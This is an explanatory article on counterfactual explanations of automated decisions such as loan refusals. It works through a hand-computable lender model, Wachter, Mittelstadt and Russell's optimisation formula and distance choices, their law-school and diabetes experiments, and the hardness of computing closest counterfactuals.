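# Closest and close counterfactual explanations of automated decisions

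## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what is it used for?

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states how the facts about a person would have had to differ for the decision to come out the other way. For example, a bank whose software turns down a loan application might tell the applicant, "If your income had been £41,000, we would have lent you the money." The name, often shortened to "counterfactual", comes from philosophy, where David Lewis published in 1973 on conditionals whose first half is contrary to fact. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as explanations that an organisation can give without disclosing how its software works internally. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe them as the standard approach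 in machine learning to helping people understand decisions about themselves and see what might change later ones.

### From features to a decision

Organisations use models to decide who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and which students to accuse of cheating. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) explain in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the decision-maker in each case cares about something it cannot observe, such as whether an applicant will repay. It relies instead on features, which are measured facts like income or age that correlate with repayment. A model, usually built by machine learning on past cases, turns these features into a numerical score, and the lender approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold. The lender sets the threshold according to how many mistaken approvals and refusals it will accept.

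A counterfactual explanation concerns a decision, which is different from a score. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that a lender may weigh an applicant's estimated risk of default against the expected profit, and approve a fairly risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough.

Take a lender simple enough to work out by hand. It looks at three features: income and debt, both in thousands of pounds, and years in the current job. Its model is

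score = income − 2 × debt + 2 × years in the job,

and it approves at 25 or more. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job scores 30 − 20 + 4 = 14. That is 11 points short, and the lender refuses.

Each combination of the three features is a point in three-dimensional space. The decision boundary is the surface where the decision switches, here the flat plane on which the score is exactly 25. The applicant is on the refusal side, and every counterfactual for this applicant is a point on the approval side. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees can have a boundary that bends, folds back or breaks into separate pieces, which causes most of the practical difficulty. The definitions below do not depend on the boundary's shape.

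The applicant does not know the formula. Someone with black-box access can "design inputs for a system, query it, and analyze the resulting outputs" (*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, 2024), but cannot read the model itself. White-box access includes the model's internal weights. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the research literature leans towards explanation methods that assume only black-box access, even though the lender owns the model.

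Black-box access is enough to test a counterfactual. A user can enter an income of 41, leave the other inputs unchanged, and see whether the decision changes. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that this makes causes inside a computer system easier to establish than causes in nature. However, the test only shows what causes the system's decision. If the model approves an income of 41, that is not evidence that people who earn more repay more reliably.

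### Valid, close, closest, irreducible

A counterfactual is valid if the model returns the other decision for it (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020, *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*). Some later work uses a stricter definition. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) calls advice to a loan applicant valid if the applicant follows it, reapplies and gets the loan. The lender may have updated its model by then. The first definition concerns only the model that made the decision, so a single query to that model shows whether a counterfactual is valid. With debt and years unchanged, an income of 40 scores 24 and fails, while incomes of 41, 50 and 400 all succeed.

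Validity alone leaves far too many candidates. Verma and colleagues imagine an applicant, Alice, for whom a rise of either $10,000 or $50,000 would be enough. The smaller rise is more useful to her. Comparing changes across different features requires a distance function, a rule that turns all the differences between two sets of feature values into one number. For the example lender, the distance is the sum of the changes, each divided by the typical spread of that feature among applicants. The spreads are 10 for income, 4 for debt and 2 for years in the job. Wachter and colleagues suggested a distance of this form. The division puts pounds and years on one scale, so 10 more in income and 2 more years in the job each count as a distance of 1.

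Here are three valid counterfactuals for the refused applicant. Whatever the table does not mention stays as it was.

| Changed facts | Score | Distance | Closest? | Irreducible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 41 | 25 | 1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Income 38, debt 7 | 28 | 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.55 | No | Yes |
| Income 42, debt 9 | 28 | 1.2 + 0.25 = 1.45 | No | No |

A counterfactual is closest if no other valid one lies at a smaller distance from the person's data. For income 41 the proof is short. One unit of distance buys 10 points of score when it goes into income, 8 when it goes into debt and 4 when it goes into years in the job. No mixture can beat 10 points per unit, so gaining 11 points takes a distance of at least 1.1, and income 41 achieves exactly that. (Had the lender demanded more than 25, strictly speaking no closest counterfactual would exist: 41.1 would do, so would 41.01, and so on down.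 Rounding to whole pounds removes the problem.)

Which counterfactual is closest depends on the distance function. With the same model and applicant, if the typical spread of incomes were 5 instead of 10, an income of 41 would be at a distance of 2.2. The closest counterfactual would then be a debt of 4.5, at a distance of 1.375.

A close counterfactual is a valid one at a small distance, though a nearer one may exist. Income 38 with debt 7 and income 42 with debt 9 are both close in this sense. How small the distance has to be is a matter of judgement.

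Besides being too far from the original case, a counterfactual can include unnecessary changes. In "income 42, debt 9", returning the debt to 10 gives a score of 26, which is still an approval. The debt change is idle, meaning that it can be undone without losing the new decision. An applicant who raised their income to 42 and also paid off £1,000 of debt would have gained nothing from the debt payment. In "income 38, debt 7", both changes are needed. Returning the debt to 10 lowers the score to 22, and returning the income to 30 lowers it to 20, both of which are refusals. A counterfactual is irreducible if undoing any change or group of changes would lose the new decision.

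The term "irreducibility" comes from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who build on earlier work by Martens and Provost on explaining how software classifies documents. They make it part of the definition of an explanation. A set of features explains a decision only if changing the whole set changes the decision and changing any smaller part of it does not. This requirement is meant to keep superfluous features out. One can check irreducibility, like validity, from outside the system. Checking an explanation with two changes takes two further queries, and checking one with three takes six, because one also has to undo the changes in pairs.

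Under the distance used here, every closest counterfactual is irreducible, because undoing an idle change always shortens the distance, but some irreducible counterfactuals, such as income 38 with debt 7, are not closest. A padded counterfactual can also be nearer than an irreducible one, as the table shows with a padded one at 1.45 and an irreducible one at 1.55. Removing the idle debt change from the padded one leaves income 42, at 1.2, which is irreducible but still not closest. An irreducible counterfactual can also change a feature by more than necessary. With debt at 7, an income of 35 would already reach 25 points, so 38 is £3,000 more than the applicant needs, although some rise is still necessary. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses logic to make a similar distinction between explanations from which no feature can be dropped and explanations in terms of the closest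 possible world.

"Minimal" is used in two senses throughout this literature. In *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, Guidotti (2022) distinguishes sparsity, which means changing as few features as possible, from proximity, which means keeping the total difference small. For the example lender, an income of 41 is minimal in both senses, but in general a person may have to choose between one large change and several small ones.

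### Understanding, contestation and recourse

Wachter and colleagues proposed three possible aims for explanations: to help a person understand a decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what would have to change for a better result in future. The explanation "if your income had been 41, the lender would have approved" can serve all three aims, but the applicant uses it differently for each.

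A counterfactual helps the applicant understand the decision by showing that income mattered and by how much it fell short, given the other facts. Researchers differ on whether this amounts to a reason. Verma and colleagues hold that counterfactuals offer suggestions and do not explicitly answer the "why" of a decision, whereas Guidotti holds that they answer it by showing which changes would have reversed the result. Both have a point, because the applicant does not learn that their debt lowered the score by 20 points, but the more familiar alternative, a list of weights for how much each feature contributed to the score, can mislead about the decision in a way that a counterfactual cannot. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a model with three yes-or-no features and a score of A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, where the system acts if the score is 1 or more. When all three features are present,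 the score is 22. SHAP, a popular method for computing such weights, gives A₃ a weight of 10 and each of the others 6. Yet removing A₃ never changes the decision, whether or not the other two are present. The only counterfactual is to remove A₁ and A₂ together.

Contestation means challenging a past decision as mistaken or illegitimate so that someone reviews or reverses it. Suppose the lender's file has missed a second job, and the applicant really earns 42. The counterfactual shows the applicant which entry to check, and with the correct figure the same model gives 26 points and an approval. Wachter and colleagues argue that without this help, a person may have to look through everything an organisation holds on them to find the error that affected the decision. People can also contest decisions that were based on accurate data. Huang and Grote discuss a rejected job applicant who would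 have got an interview had they been white, with all else the same. That applicant accepts that the file is accurate but objects to race having made any difference.

Now suppose the file is right and the income is 30. Accurate decisions can still be unwelcome, as Wachter and colleagues remark, and a challenge may be hopeless or cost too much. The applicant can instead look for better-paid work and apply again. Changing one's circumstances so that a future decision comes out differently is called recourse. In Huang and Grote's example, a job applicant learns that one more internship would have led to an interview, and then finds another internship.

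Contestation looks back at a decision that the person presumes to be wrong, while recourse looks forward from a decision that the person accepts. Freiesleben and colleagues express the difference in terms of what the lender was trying to predict, which is whether the applicant would repay. Someone who seeks recourse grants that they would probably not have repaid, and wants to become someone who gets the loan and repays it. Someone who contests maintains that they would have repaid all along, and wants the decision corrected to match. Huang and Grote call recourse cooperative and contestation adversarial, since an organisation may have good reason to hope that nobody finds its mistakes. They add that the two differ in which decision the person is trying to change, but not strictly in whether they concern the past or the future, because a person planning ahead still needs to know what drove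 the old decision, and a challenger may cite a policy change that has yet to take effect.

The features that matter also tend to depend on what the explanation is for. Income is useful for recourse because people can sometimes raise it. Someone alleging discrimination would instead want to see race, sex and age varied, which is useless for recourse because people cannot readily change them.

Much of the technical literature ignores the distinction. Ganesh and colleagues state that they use "algorithmic recourse" and "counterfactual explanations" interchangeably. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) equate a counterfactual for an unfavourable decision with recourse. Freiesleben and colleagues complain, with some justification, that contestation has received far less technical attention than recourse.

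A second mismatch is between how researchers define counterfactual explanations and what their software computes. Wachter and colleagues described the ideal counterfactual as the one that alters a person's data as little as possible, and that ideal has since become a definition. Guidotti makes minimal difference part of the concept. Ganesh and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as the closest point that flips the prediction, and report that this exact definition is still popular in research on recourse. Under a strict reading of it, "income 38, debt 7" would not be a counterfactual explanation.

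Yet an applicant is likely to receive a counterfactual like "income 38, debt 7". Artelt and colleagues find that most methods in use are heuristics, search procedures that return good candidates without proving that no better one exists. Where features are categories, such as marital status or type of housing, the most popular methods are evolutionary ones, which randomly vary a pool of candidates and keep the best. These methods usually find a valid counterfactual but cannot guarantee that it is the closest. Freiesleben and colleagues note the same gap in a footnote and suggest that maximal closeness matters less for contesting a decision than for recourse. If most generators now return close counterfactuals, what does an applicant lose by receiving the one at 1.55 without learning of the one at 1.1?

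## What did Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose?

Wachter and colleagues defined a counterfactual explanation as a statement that gives the score a person received and the feature values that produced it, followed by other values for those features and the score the model would have returned for them. The definition does not limit how far apart the two sets of values may be, so "income 38, debt 7" qualifies. In the next sentence, they describe the ideal counterfactual as representing "a closest world" in which the score is different. They designed their search method to find this ideal, but they often recommend giving people counterfactuals that fall short of it.

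Wachter and colleagues published the article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in May 2018. Its text differs in places from earlier drafts, one of which contains figures that are useful for checking the method.

### Possible worlds and sensitive beliefs

The phrase "closest possible world" comes from David Lewis's theory of conditionals. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been. In *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, Lewis (1981) considers the claim that if he looked in his pocket for a penny, he would find one. The claim is true if he finds a penny in every closest world in which he looks, meaning every such world that differs from the actual world no more than his looking requires. If there really is a penny in his pocket, a world where he looks and the pocket is empty differs needlessly from the actual one, so it does not count.

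The same test works on the refused applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job. "If your income had been 41, we would have lent you the money" is true, because the lender approves in the closest worlds where the income is 41, which are those where the debt and the years stay the same. The conditional is also true if it begins "if your income had been 38 and your debt 7" or "if your income had been 400". Every valid counterfactual is a true conditional. Lewis uses closeness to decide whether a conditional with a given if-part is true, whereas Wachter and colleagues use it to choose the if-part, by looking for the smallest change that brings approval. A lender who reports "income 38, debt 7" is therefore telling the truth, and omits only that a smaller change would also have been enough.

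The second borrowed idea comes from the theory of knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in 1981 Robert Nozick proposed the sensitivity condition, under which a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Someone who reads "noon" off a stopped clock fails this condition, because they would have believed it was noon at any other hour too.

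Wachter and colleagues adapt the condition by using two propositions where Nozick has one: if q were false, S would not believe p. They claim that q then explains why S believes p. Here S can be the lender's model, p the judgement that this applicant is too risky, and q a fact about the applicant. Such a statement describes only what S believes, and the belief may be silly. Their example is someone who trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, even though it has no bearing on whether the person deserves it. A counterfactual explanation of a bad model can therefore be correct, and giving one doesn't require knowing what causes people to repay loans.

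The adapted condition works better for yes-or-no facts than for numbers. Let q be "the applicant's income is 30". The closest worlds in which q is false are those where the income is slightly above or below 30, and the lender refuses in all of them. Taken literally, the condition implies that income does not explain the refusal, even though a rise to 41 would reverse it. The definition avoids this problem by naming particular new values instead of only denying the old ones. Someone must then choose which new values to name, and the ideal of the closest world is a rule for making that choice.

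Wachter and colleagues consider their approach closer in execution to that of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, than to that of Lewis. Pearl's "mini-surgeries" set a variable to a new value by hand, without asking what would have caused that value. Wachter and colleagues' method also treats the features as independent, so changing income leaves the others the same. In practice, a change in income can come with changes in other features. If the refused applicant reaches an income of 41 by changing employer, the years in the job drop from 2 to 0, the score is 41 − 20 + 0 = 21, and the lender refuses again.

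Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell knew about this problem, and mention a career change that raises income as a case where the advice may fail. They give two reasons for ignoring causes. First, people can use a counterfactual to check their records for mistakes, and mistakes in different entries are plausibly independent, since a clerk who mistypes an income leaves the debt entry untouched. Second, an accurate causal model of variables such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies is extremely hard to build and even harder to explain to lay people. The first reason is a good defence of using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but it does little to justify using them for recourse, where the applicant has to actually make the change.

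### The formula and how a computer solves it

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match known answers, while the data stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's data until the output matches a target. In symbols, they look for

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the person's actual features, x′ is a candidate counterfactual, f(x′) is the model's score for that candidate, and y′ is the desired score. The first term penalizes missing the desired score. Squaring makes the penalty grow quickly with the size of the miss, and penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance function. The positive number λ (lambda) sets how heavily a miss counts compared with a unit of distance.

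The maximum over λ makes the target a strict requirement. A candidate that scores exactly y′ has zero penalty for every λ, but the penalty for any other candidate grows without limit as λ increases. Since only candidates that score exactly y′ have a finite total, minimizing over x′ in the formula as written gives a closest point with that score.

No computer can set λ to infinity. In practice one fixes a value of λ, finds the best x′ for it, raises λ, and repeats until the score is near enough to the target. The example lender shows what happens on the way. Let the target be 25. Only the income changes, since it buys the most points per unit of distance. If income rises by r (in thousands of pounds), the score is 14 + r and the distance is r/10, so the quantity to minimise is

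λ(r − 11)² + r/10.

Its slope is 2λ(r − 11) + 1/10. Setting the slope to zero gives r = 11 − 0.05/λ.

| λ | Rise in income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0 | 14 | Refused |
| 0.01 | 6 | 20 | Refused |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 24.5 | Refused |
| 1 | 10.95 | 24.95 | Refused |
| 10 | 10.995 | 24.995 | Refused |

(In the first row the formula gives a negative number. Misses are so cheap there that the best candidate is the applicant's present situation.)

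The candidate approaches the decision boundary but never reaches it. Very near the boundary the penalty is almost flat, while each pound less of income still reduces the distance by the same amount, so the minimum always lies slightly short of the boundary. Whoever runs the search has to choose a tolerance at which to stop. A result within that tolerance can still be invalid, as an income of 40.95 comes within 0.05 points of the target but still leads to a refusal. One remedy is to round up to 41, and another is to set the target slightly above the threshold. With a target of 26 and λ = 1, the search returns a rise of 11.95, which gives a score of 25.95, and the lender approves. The distance is 1.195 instead of 1.1, about 9% more than the applicant needs.

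Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, to run the search at each value of λ. Adam repeatedly computes the direction in which the objective falls and takes a small step that way, adjusting the step size based on recent slopes. They thought the choice of algorithm was relatively unimportant, since any optimiser that could train the model seemed to work equally well.

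This way of searching has two limits. Computing slopes normally requires white-box access, so "without opening the black box" in the title describes what the applicant sees, not what the lender's engineers do. The score must also change smoothly enough to have useful slopes. A decision tree's score is flat almost everywhere and then jumps. On a flat stretch, the slope doesn't show which way to move, and if the score jumps from 20 to 28, no candidate scores the target of 25.

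### How far is one person from another?

The formula leaves d open. Wachter and colleagues suggest the kind of sum already used for the example lender, with the median absolute deviation, or MAD, as the measure of a feature's typical spread. To compute it for a feature, one finds the median value among all applicants, then how far each applicant is from that median, and then the median of those gaps:

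MADₖ = median of |xⱼₖ − median of xₖ| over all applicants j,

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

Suppose five applicants have incomes of 20, 28, 30, 40 and 200, in thousands of pounds. The median is 30. The incomes differ from it by 10, 2, 0, 10 and 170, and the median of these differences, the MAD, is 10. The standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, is about 68, almost entirely because of the one rich applicant. Dividing by 68 would make an extra £11,000 look trivial for everybody. The MAD would still be 10 if the rich applicant earned 2,000.

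The distance adds up absolute changes and is also called the Manhattan distance, after the city's street grid, or the L1 norm. Euclidean distance, the straight line, instead squares the changes, adds them and takes the square root. The choice affects how many features change. For the example lender, with the same spreads, the closest point at 25 in Euclidean distance has an income of about 36.1, a debt of about 8.0 and roughly 2.5 years in the job, so all three features change a little. Squaring makes the first small step in any feature add almost nothing to the distance, so several small steps give a shorter distance than one large one. Under the Manhattan distance, every step in a feature adds as much as the one before, so the closest point changes only the feature that has the most effect per unit of distance, which here means raising income to 41. With a curved decision boundary, or a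 cap on how far a feature may move, the Manhattan distance can still lead to two or three changes, but it tends to keep the list short, which people find easier to understand.

The formula fails for a yes-or-no feature unless exactly half of the people fall on each side, because the MAD is otherwise 0 and the formula divides by it. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants own a home, with owners coded as 1 and everyone else as 0. The median is 0. Eighty applicants are at a gap of 0 from it and twenty at a gap of 1, so the median gap, which is the MAD, is also 0. The same happens with counts such as past defaults if more than half of the applicants have none.

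The applicant's explanation depends on how the programmer handles the zero. If the programmer treats a change in home ownership as infinitely distant, it never appears in a counterfactual, however much home ownership affected the decision. Suppose instead that the programmer replaces the zero with another number, and that owning a home would add 15 points to the refused applicant's score. With a replacement of 1, becoming a homeowner is at a distance of 1, closer than the income of 41, which is at 1.1. With a replacement of 0.5, becoming a homeowner is at a distance of 2, so the income of 41 is closer. Wachter and colleagues do not discuss the problem, although race is a yes-or-no feature in their law-school data. Since race changes in some of their published results, they presumably gave it some other weight.

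Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell do not present any distance as the correct one and leave the choice to future research. They observe that philosophers have long debated how to measure the distance between worlds without reaching a consensus. Philosophers usually suppose that closeness depends on weighing different respects of similarity against each other. In *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, Kment asks which weights are right and rejects Lewis's answer because of several counterexamples. The lender's engineers face a cruder version of the same question when they choose the numbers by which to divide pounds and years.

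### Law students and diabetes patients

In the first of two experiments, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, on records of law students. It predicted a student's average first-year grade from their race, grade-point average before law school (GPA) and entrance exam score. They scaled the predictions so that 0 was average, and asked what would have to be different for a student's predicted grade to be 0. For students with above-average predictions, the counterfactual therefore describes how they could have done worse.

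Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tried three distance functions: plain Euclidean distance, Euclidean distance with each feature scaled by its standard deviation, and Manhattan distance with MAD weights. An earlier draft gives figures for four students under the two Euclidean versions, and two of the students are enough to show the pattern.

| | Race | Exam | GPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First student, actual (predicted −0.19)** | 0 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
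| Plain Euclidean | −0.65 | 30.7 | 3.7 |
| Plain Euclidean, race restricted to 0 or 1 | 0 | 31.2 | 4.4 |
| Scaled Euclidean, race restricted to 0 or 1 | 0 | 33.0 | 3.3 |
| **Second student, actual (predicted 0.26)** | 0 | 36 | 3.9 |
| Plain Euclidean | 2.02 | 39.2 | 2.6 |
| Plain Euclidean, race restricted to 0 or 1 | 0 | 38.2 | 1.2 |
| Scaled Euclidean, race restricted to 0 or 1 | 0 | 32.3 | 3.8 |

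The data code race as 0 or 1, so −0.65 and 2.02 are meaningless. Limiting race to values between 0 and 1 would not have been enough, because another student's counterfactual had a race value of 0.49. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. This is easy with one such feature, but ten yes-or-no features would require 1,024 searches.

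Even with race fixed, the first student's counterfactual needs a grade-point average (GPA) of 4.4, although American GPAs normally stop at 4.0. Plain Euclidean distance treats a change of one grade point as equal to a change of one exam point, even though GPA has a far smaller range, so the search changes the GPA a lot. When Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell scaled both features and kept the same model, the change shifted almost entirely to the exam, and the first student needed a score of 33.0 instead of 30.5.

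In the published version, the counterfactuals under the MAD-weighted distance change race for only two students, both Black. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell infer that the model's predictions for these two depended on race.

A search that minimizes only distance can return impossible races and grades, such as a student with a race of −0.65. Wachter and colleagues raise a more serious form of this problem with images. Researchers had already found that tiny alterations to a picture can make a network mislabel it. DeepFool, a method from 2016, defines such an alteration as the smallest change to an image that switches its label, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". The altered pictures seem to lie slightly outside the set of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that it matters at least as much that a counterfactual comes from a possible world as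 that it is close, and that counterfactuals are not yet reliable as explanations for data like images.

The second experiment used medical records of Pima women, from a database for predicting the risk of diabetes. A network of the same design returned a risk score between 0 and 1 from features such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell asked what would have to be different for a person's score to be 0.5. They used the Manhattan distance and kept every feature within its range in the training data. The first person would have scored 0.5 with a serum insulin level of 154.3 two hours into the test, and the second with a level of 169.5. The third needed two changes, a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5.

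These answers are short enough to read out to a patient, and Wachter and colleagues compare them to rules of thumb that doctors already use, such as treating a body mass index over 40 as a sign of higher risk. All three counterfactuals lead to a score of 0.51 rather than the target of 0.5, a difference the tolerance allows. That is close enough for describing a risk score. But if a clinic treated everyone at 0.5 or above, and one of these women had started above that, her counterfactual would not be valid because she would still be treated.

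Both experiments demonstrate the method on only a few people. The method returned readable answers on small networks, but nobody computed the true closest counterfactuals to check whether those answers were the closest.

### A closest counterfactual may not exist, or there may be several

A lender that requires a score strictly above 25 has no closest counterfactual to offer, but one that also approves a score of exactly 25 does. A closest counterfactual exists whenever at least one valid counterfactual exists, the score varies continuously with numerical features, and a score equal to the threshold counts as an approval. The approval region then includes its edge, so a search that finds nearer and nearer valid points closes in on a point that is also valid. If the model's score jumps, as in a decision tree, whether a closest counterfactual exists depends on whether the rule at the jump is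 "more than 40" or "40 or more".

Lewis also worried that there might be no closest world. The assumption that there always is one, provided there are any relevant worlds, is called the Limit Assumption. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and John Pollock build it into their theories of conditionals. Lewis grants that it makes the logic simpler, but he declines to impose it because he thinks it is likely to conflict with any account of where the ordering of worlds comes from. He points out that it can fail if the ordering is based on a weighted sum of degrees of similarity in various respects, and the distance function of Wachter and colleagues is such a sum.

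Without the assumption, the simple rule for conditionals gives wrong results. If there is no closest world in which the strict lender approves, then anything holds in "every closest world" where it does, and the sentence "If we had approved you, you would have been an astronaut" comes out true. Lewis repairs the rule by no longer requiring a closest world. Roughly, a conditional is true if the then-part holds in all the sufficiently close worlds where the if-part holds. Every approval by the strict lender within a distance of 1.11 involves an income above £40,000, so it is true that the applicant, if approved after as little change as possible, would have earned more than that, even though no smallest change exists. The lack of a smallest change makes no practical difference to the applicant, because an income of £41,010 is valid and no alternative that changes only the income can improve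 on it by more than £10.

Ties have larger consequences. Suppose the typical spread of debts were 5 instead of 4. Reducing debt by one unit of distance would then add 10 points to the score, the same as raising income by one unit. The closest counterfactuals, all at a distance of 1.1, would include an income of 41 with the debt unchanged, a debt of 4.5 with the income unchanged, and every mixture in between, such as an income of 36 with a debt of 7.5. But an applicant may be able to earn £11,000 more and not be able to owe £5,500 less, or the reverse.

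Philosophers also disagree about ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* lists uniqueness, the rule that at most one world is closest, among the constraints proposed in addition to the Limit Assumption. Stalnaker forbids ties and treats an apparent tie as a matter our language leaves undecided. Lewis permits them. On his account, if a higher income and a lower debt are equally close routes to approval, it is false that the applicant would have had a higher income if approved, and also false that they would have had a lower debt. They would have had one or the other, or some of each. A lender that reports only "income 41" has chosen for the applicant, probably only because its software returned whichever point it reached first.

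### Several close worlds instead of the closest

The wording of the ideal, "a closest world", allows for ties. Wachter and colleagues go further and write that in many situations it may be more helpful to give a person several diverse counterfactuals, corresponding to relevant or informative "close possible worlds", than to give the single closest one. Later definitions tend to leave this out. Which counterfactuals are relevant depends on the case, including whether the person can change a given feature and how likely such a change is in the real world. Wachter and colleagues repeat the recommendation in their conclusion, and their abstract mentions both the smallest change to the world and "a close possible world".

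One of their examples comes from older software that followed explicit rules. A program recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit, and its rule requires both. This gives two counterfactuals. The program would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower, nor if there had been no trade deficit. Someone who wants to understand the recommendation needs both counterfactuals, so it would be odd to report only the first because lower inflation is, by some measure, a slightly smaller change than the end of a trade deficit.

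Under this advice, it is better for a lender to give the refused applicant "income 41", "debt 4.5" and "income 38, debt 7" together than to report only the first. The advice does not justify reporting just any valid point, since a single counterfactual at 1.55 is neither the closest nor a diverse set. Wachter and colleagues do not specify how near a close world has to be or how many of them a person should receive, and they describe setting such requirements as a very different challenge from the old one of measuring closeness. However, they expect counterfactuals to protect trade secrets and prevent people from gaming the system only if there are reasonable limits on how many a lender must provide. Each additional counterfactual reveals more about the model to both the applicant and competitors.

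### Local minima

Their own software could not guarantee the closest counterfactual in any case. Adam moves downhill from its starting point until every small step leads up again. It has then reached a local minimum, which may not be the lowest point overall. This is not a problem for the example lender, because the score is a simple sum and the objective has only one minimum. With a neural network, the objective can have several. Suppose that one region of approval begins at a distance of 1.1 from the applicant and a separate region begins at 1.5. A search that starts near the second region settles on its edge, because it would have to pass through refusals, where the penalty is high, to reach the nearer region.

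Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that local minima are a concern, so they run the search many times from random starting points and keep the best result. They also suggest offering the different minima to the person as a diverse set of counterfactuals. Restarts make it more likely that the search finds the closest counterfactual, but they don't guarantee it. If one starting point in ten leads to the nearer region, ten independent runs will all miss it about 35% of the time, and nothing in the output will show that they did.

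The draft's own figures appear to contain such a miss, on a network with only three inputs. For the second law student, the plain Euclidean search, in which race could take any value, returned a race of 2.02, an exam score of 39.2 and a GPA of 2.6, at a distance of 4.0 from the student's actual record. With race restricted to 0 or 1, the search returned an exam score of 38.2 and a GPA of 1.2, with race unchanged at 0, at a distance of only 3.5. The unrestricted search could have returned this point too. Unless one of the two results missed the target score by a wide margin, the unrestricted search returned a counterfactual about 15% farther away than another that was available to it.

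## Can the closest counterfactual be computed?

For the example lender, the closest counterfactual is easy to find by hand. For neural networks and large collections of decision trees, no known method is fast in every case, but exact methods can handle many models of moderate size. These methods prove that their result is the closest counterfactual or is within a stated tolerance of the closest.

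### Models that make it easy

The example lender's score is a weighted sum, so £1,000 more income always adds one point, whatever the other features are. To find the closest counterfactual, one only has to rank the features by points per unit of distance and use each in turn, up to its limit, until the score is high enough. Income ranks first, so the applicant should get all 11 missing points from it. If the applicant could not earn more than 38, income would supply 8 points at a distance of 0.8, and cutting debt from 10 to 8.5 would supply the other 3 at a distance of 0.375, for a total distance of 1.175.

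Lenders often use scorecards, which also add up points, but the points change in jumps. In an example from *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (Navas-Palencia, 2021), an external risk estimate below 59.5 earns 5.43 points and one between 59.5 and 63.5 earns 11.62. Ranking changes by points per unit of distance can then fail. Suppose an applicant needs 11 points and can gain either 10 points at a distance of 0.8 or 11 points at a distance of 1. The first change ranks higher but leaves the applicant one point short, while the second is enough by itself. Navas-Palencia therefore used general optimisation software, which took between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds to find a counterfactual for one applicant on a 12-feature scorecard. It minimised a blend of distance and a measure of how unusual the result would be.

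The closest counterfactual is also easy to compute for a single decision tree. The tree sorts applicants by tests such as "is income above 40?" until each reaches a leaf, which holds a decision. Each leaf covers a box in the space of features. For each leaf that holds an approval, one moves the applicant's features just far enough to enter the box and adds up the distance. The smallest total gives the closest counterfactual. A tree with 1,000 leaves takes at most 1,000 such sums. In their survey of the mathematical results, Artelt and colleagues list decision trees among the few easy cases, along with monotonic models, in which increasing a feature always pushes the decision the same way.

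### Models that make it hard

Theorists usually study the yes-or-no question of whether a valid counterfactual exists within distance δ. If one exists, it is quick to check once found. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in this way. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

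For tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees, finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard under every distance function, because even finding a valid one is hard. Suppose that all features are yes-or-no facts and that each tree adds one point if a simple rule holds, such as "owns a home or has a guarantor" or "has no guarantor or has a permanent job". The lender approves only applicants who satisfy every rule. Each tree is simple, but a change that satisfies one rule may break another. Finding any approved combination of facts is then the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

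The same argument covers neural networks with yes-or-no features. Most networks in this literature are ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. One such neuron can detect that a rule has failed. For numerical features, *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. That problem includes deciding whether a network approves anyone when each feature may move only within set limits, which amounts to measuring distance by the largest single change.

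Whether the closest counterfactual can be computed efficiently for a nearest-neighbour classifier depends on how distance is measured. The classifier stores past cases and gives a new applicant the majority decision among the k most similar ones, where k is odd. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) use the same distance to find the neighbours and to measure how far the counterfactual is from the applicant. Under Euclidean distance, the points equally far from two past cases form a plane, so the approval region consists of pieces with flat sides. Standard methods find the nearest point of each piece, and for a fixed k the number of pieces grows only as a power of the number of cases.

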